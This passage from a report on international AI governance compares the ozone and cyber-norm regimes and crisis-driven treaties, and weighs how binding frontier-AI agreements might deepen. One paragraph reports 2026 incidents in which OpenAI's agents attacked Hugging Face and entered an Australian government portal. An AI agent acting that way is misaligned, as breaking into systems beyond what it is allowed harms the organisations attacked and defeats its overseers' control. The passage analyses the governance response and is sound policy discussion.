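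By contrast, an amendment to the Framework Convention takes effect only when all parties have accepted it, so any one of them can block it. A separate protocol among willing states would avoid this, though it would bind only them. China could not easily join either treaty, because a state that took no part in the negotiations can join only if all parties agree to invite it.

Conditions outside the treaty helped too. Two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could profit from substitutes. The American government also pushed for deep cuts. Frontier AI also has few producers, and compute can be measured about as well as chemicals can. But a safe model can't replace a dangerous one for customers who want the dangerous capability, and the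 American government rejects central control.

The UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace show what can happen without such conditions. In 2015 experts from 20 states, including Russia and the United States, agreed that no state should knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack, and Russia denied involvement. In 2017 the next group of experts failed to agree on a report. Governments have since created a directory of contacts and, in 2025, a permanent forum at the UN, but the norms remain voluntary and there is no system for verifying compliance.

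States had an interest in keeping cyberspace loosely regulated because their intelligence services use it. They also disagree about whether new law is necessary. Russia has long wanted a treaty, while Western governments mostly say existing law is enough. States are similarly divided over AI, and its military uses give them the same temptation to keep it loosely regulated. But AI's large data centres make it easier to monitor than malicious code, so the technical prospects for deeper agreement are better than the political ones.

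A framework for frontier AI would be more likely to deepen if it set a fixed date for negotiating the first protocol, created a scientific panel whose findings the parties must discuss, and let the parties update technical thresholds by majority vote. The Framework Convention has a forum but none of these provisions.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. Two past crises offer some support for this. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council imposed binding duties on all states to stop the financing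 of terrorism.

But a crisis doesn't reliably produce a deep agreement. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet governments didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. By then the United States had left the talks, and governments still had to negotiate the most contested part, on sharing viruses and the benefits of research. A disaster involving AI could also make rivals trust each other less, particularly if each suspects the other caused it.

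The incidents of 2026 were a mild test of the argument. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and entered an Australian government portal, governments produced the Call for Control, the American–Chinese incident channel and the Paris Declaration within about two months, but none of these is binding. The incidents increased the number of agreements far more than their depth, though a crisis that killed many people might well have a different effect.

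Binding law had made little progress by December. In October, the Dutch list showed only one ratification of the Framework Convention, by the EU in May. The latest signature was Albania's in June (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States chairs the G20 in 2026 and scheduled the leaders' summit near Miami for 14 and 15 December. Its themes for the year include lighter regulation and new technology, so a binding safety text there would be very surprising. The prospects may improve when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. LaForge and Orr would like middle powers to bring agreed red lines to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to PYMNTS.

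Even if Chatham House is right, governments can prepare before a crisis. States adopted the nuclear notification convention only five months after Chernobyl, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before. A government that waits for a disaster to start drafting may end up with whatever text is available, even one that covers only the kind of incident that just happened. States could agree now on the wording of a clause requiring them to warn each other, a list of approved testers and a procedure for halting a model, without yet agreeing to be bound by it. Negotiating these well would take months.
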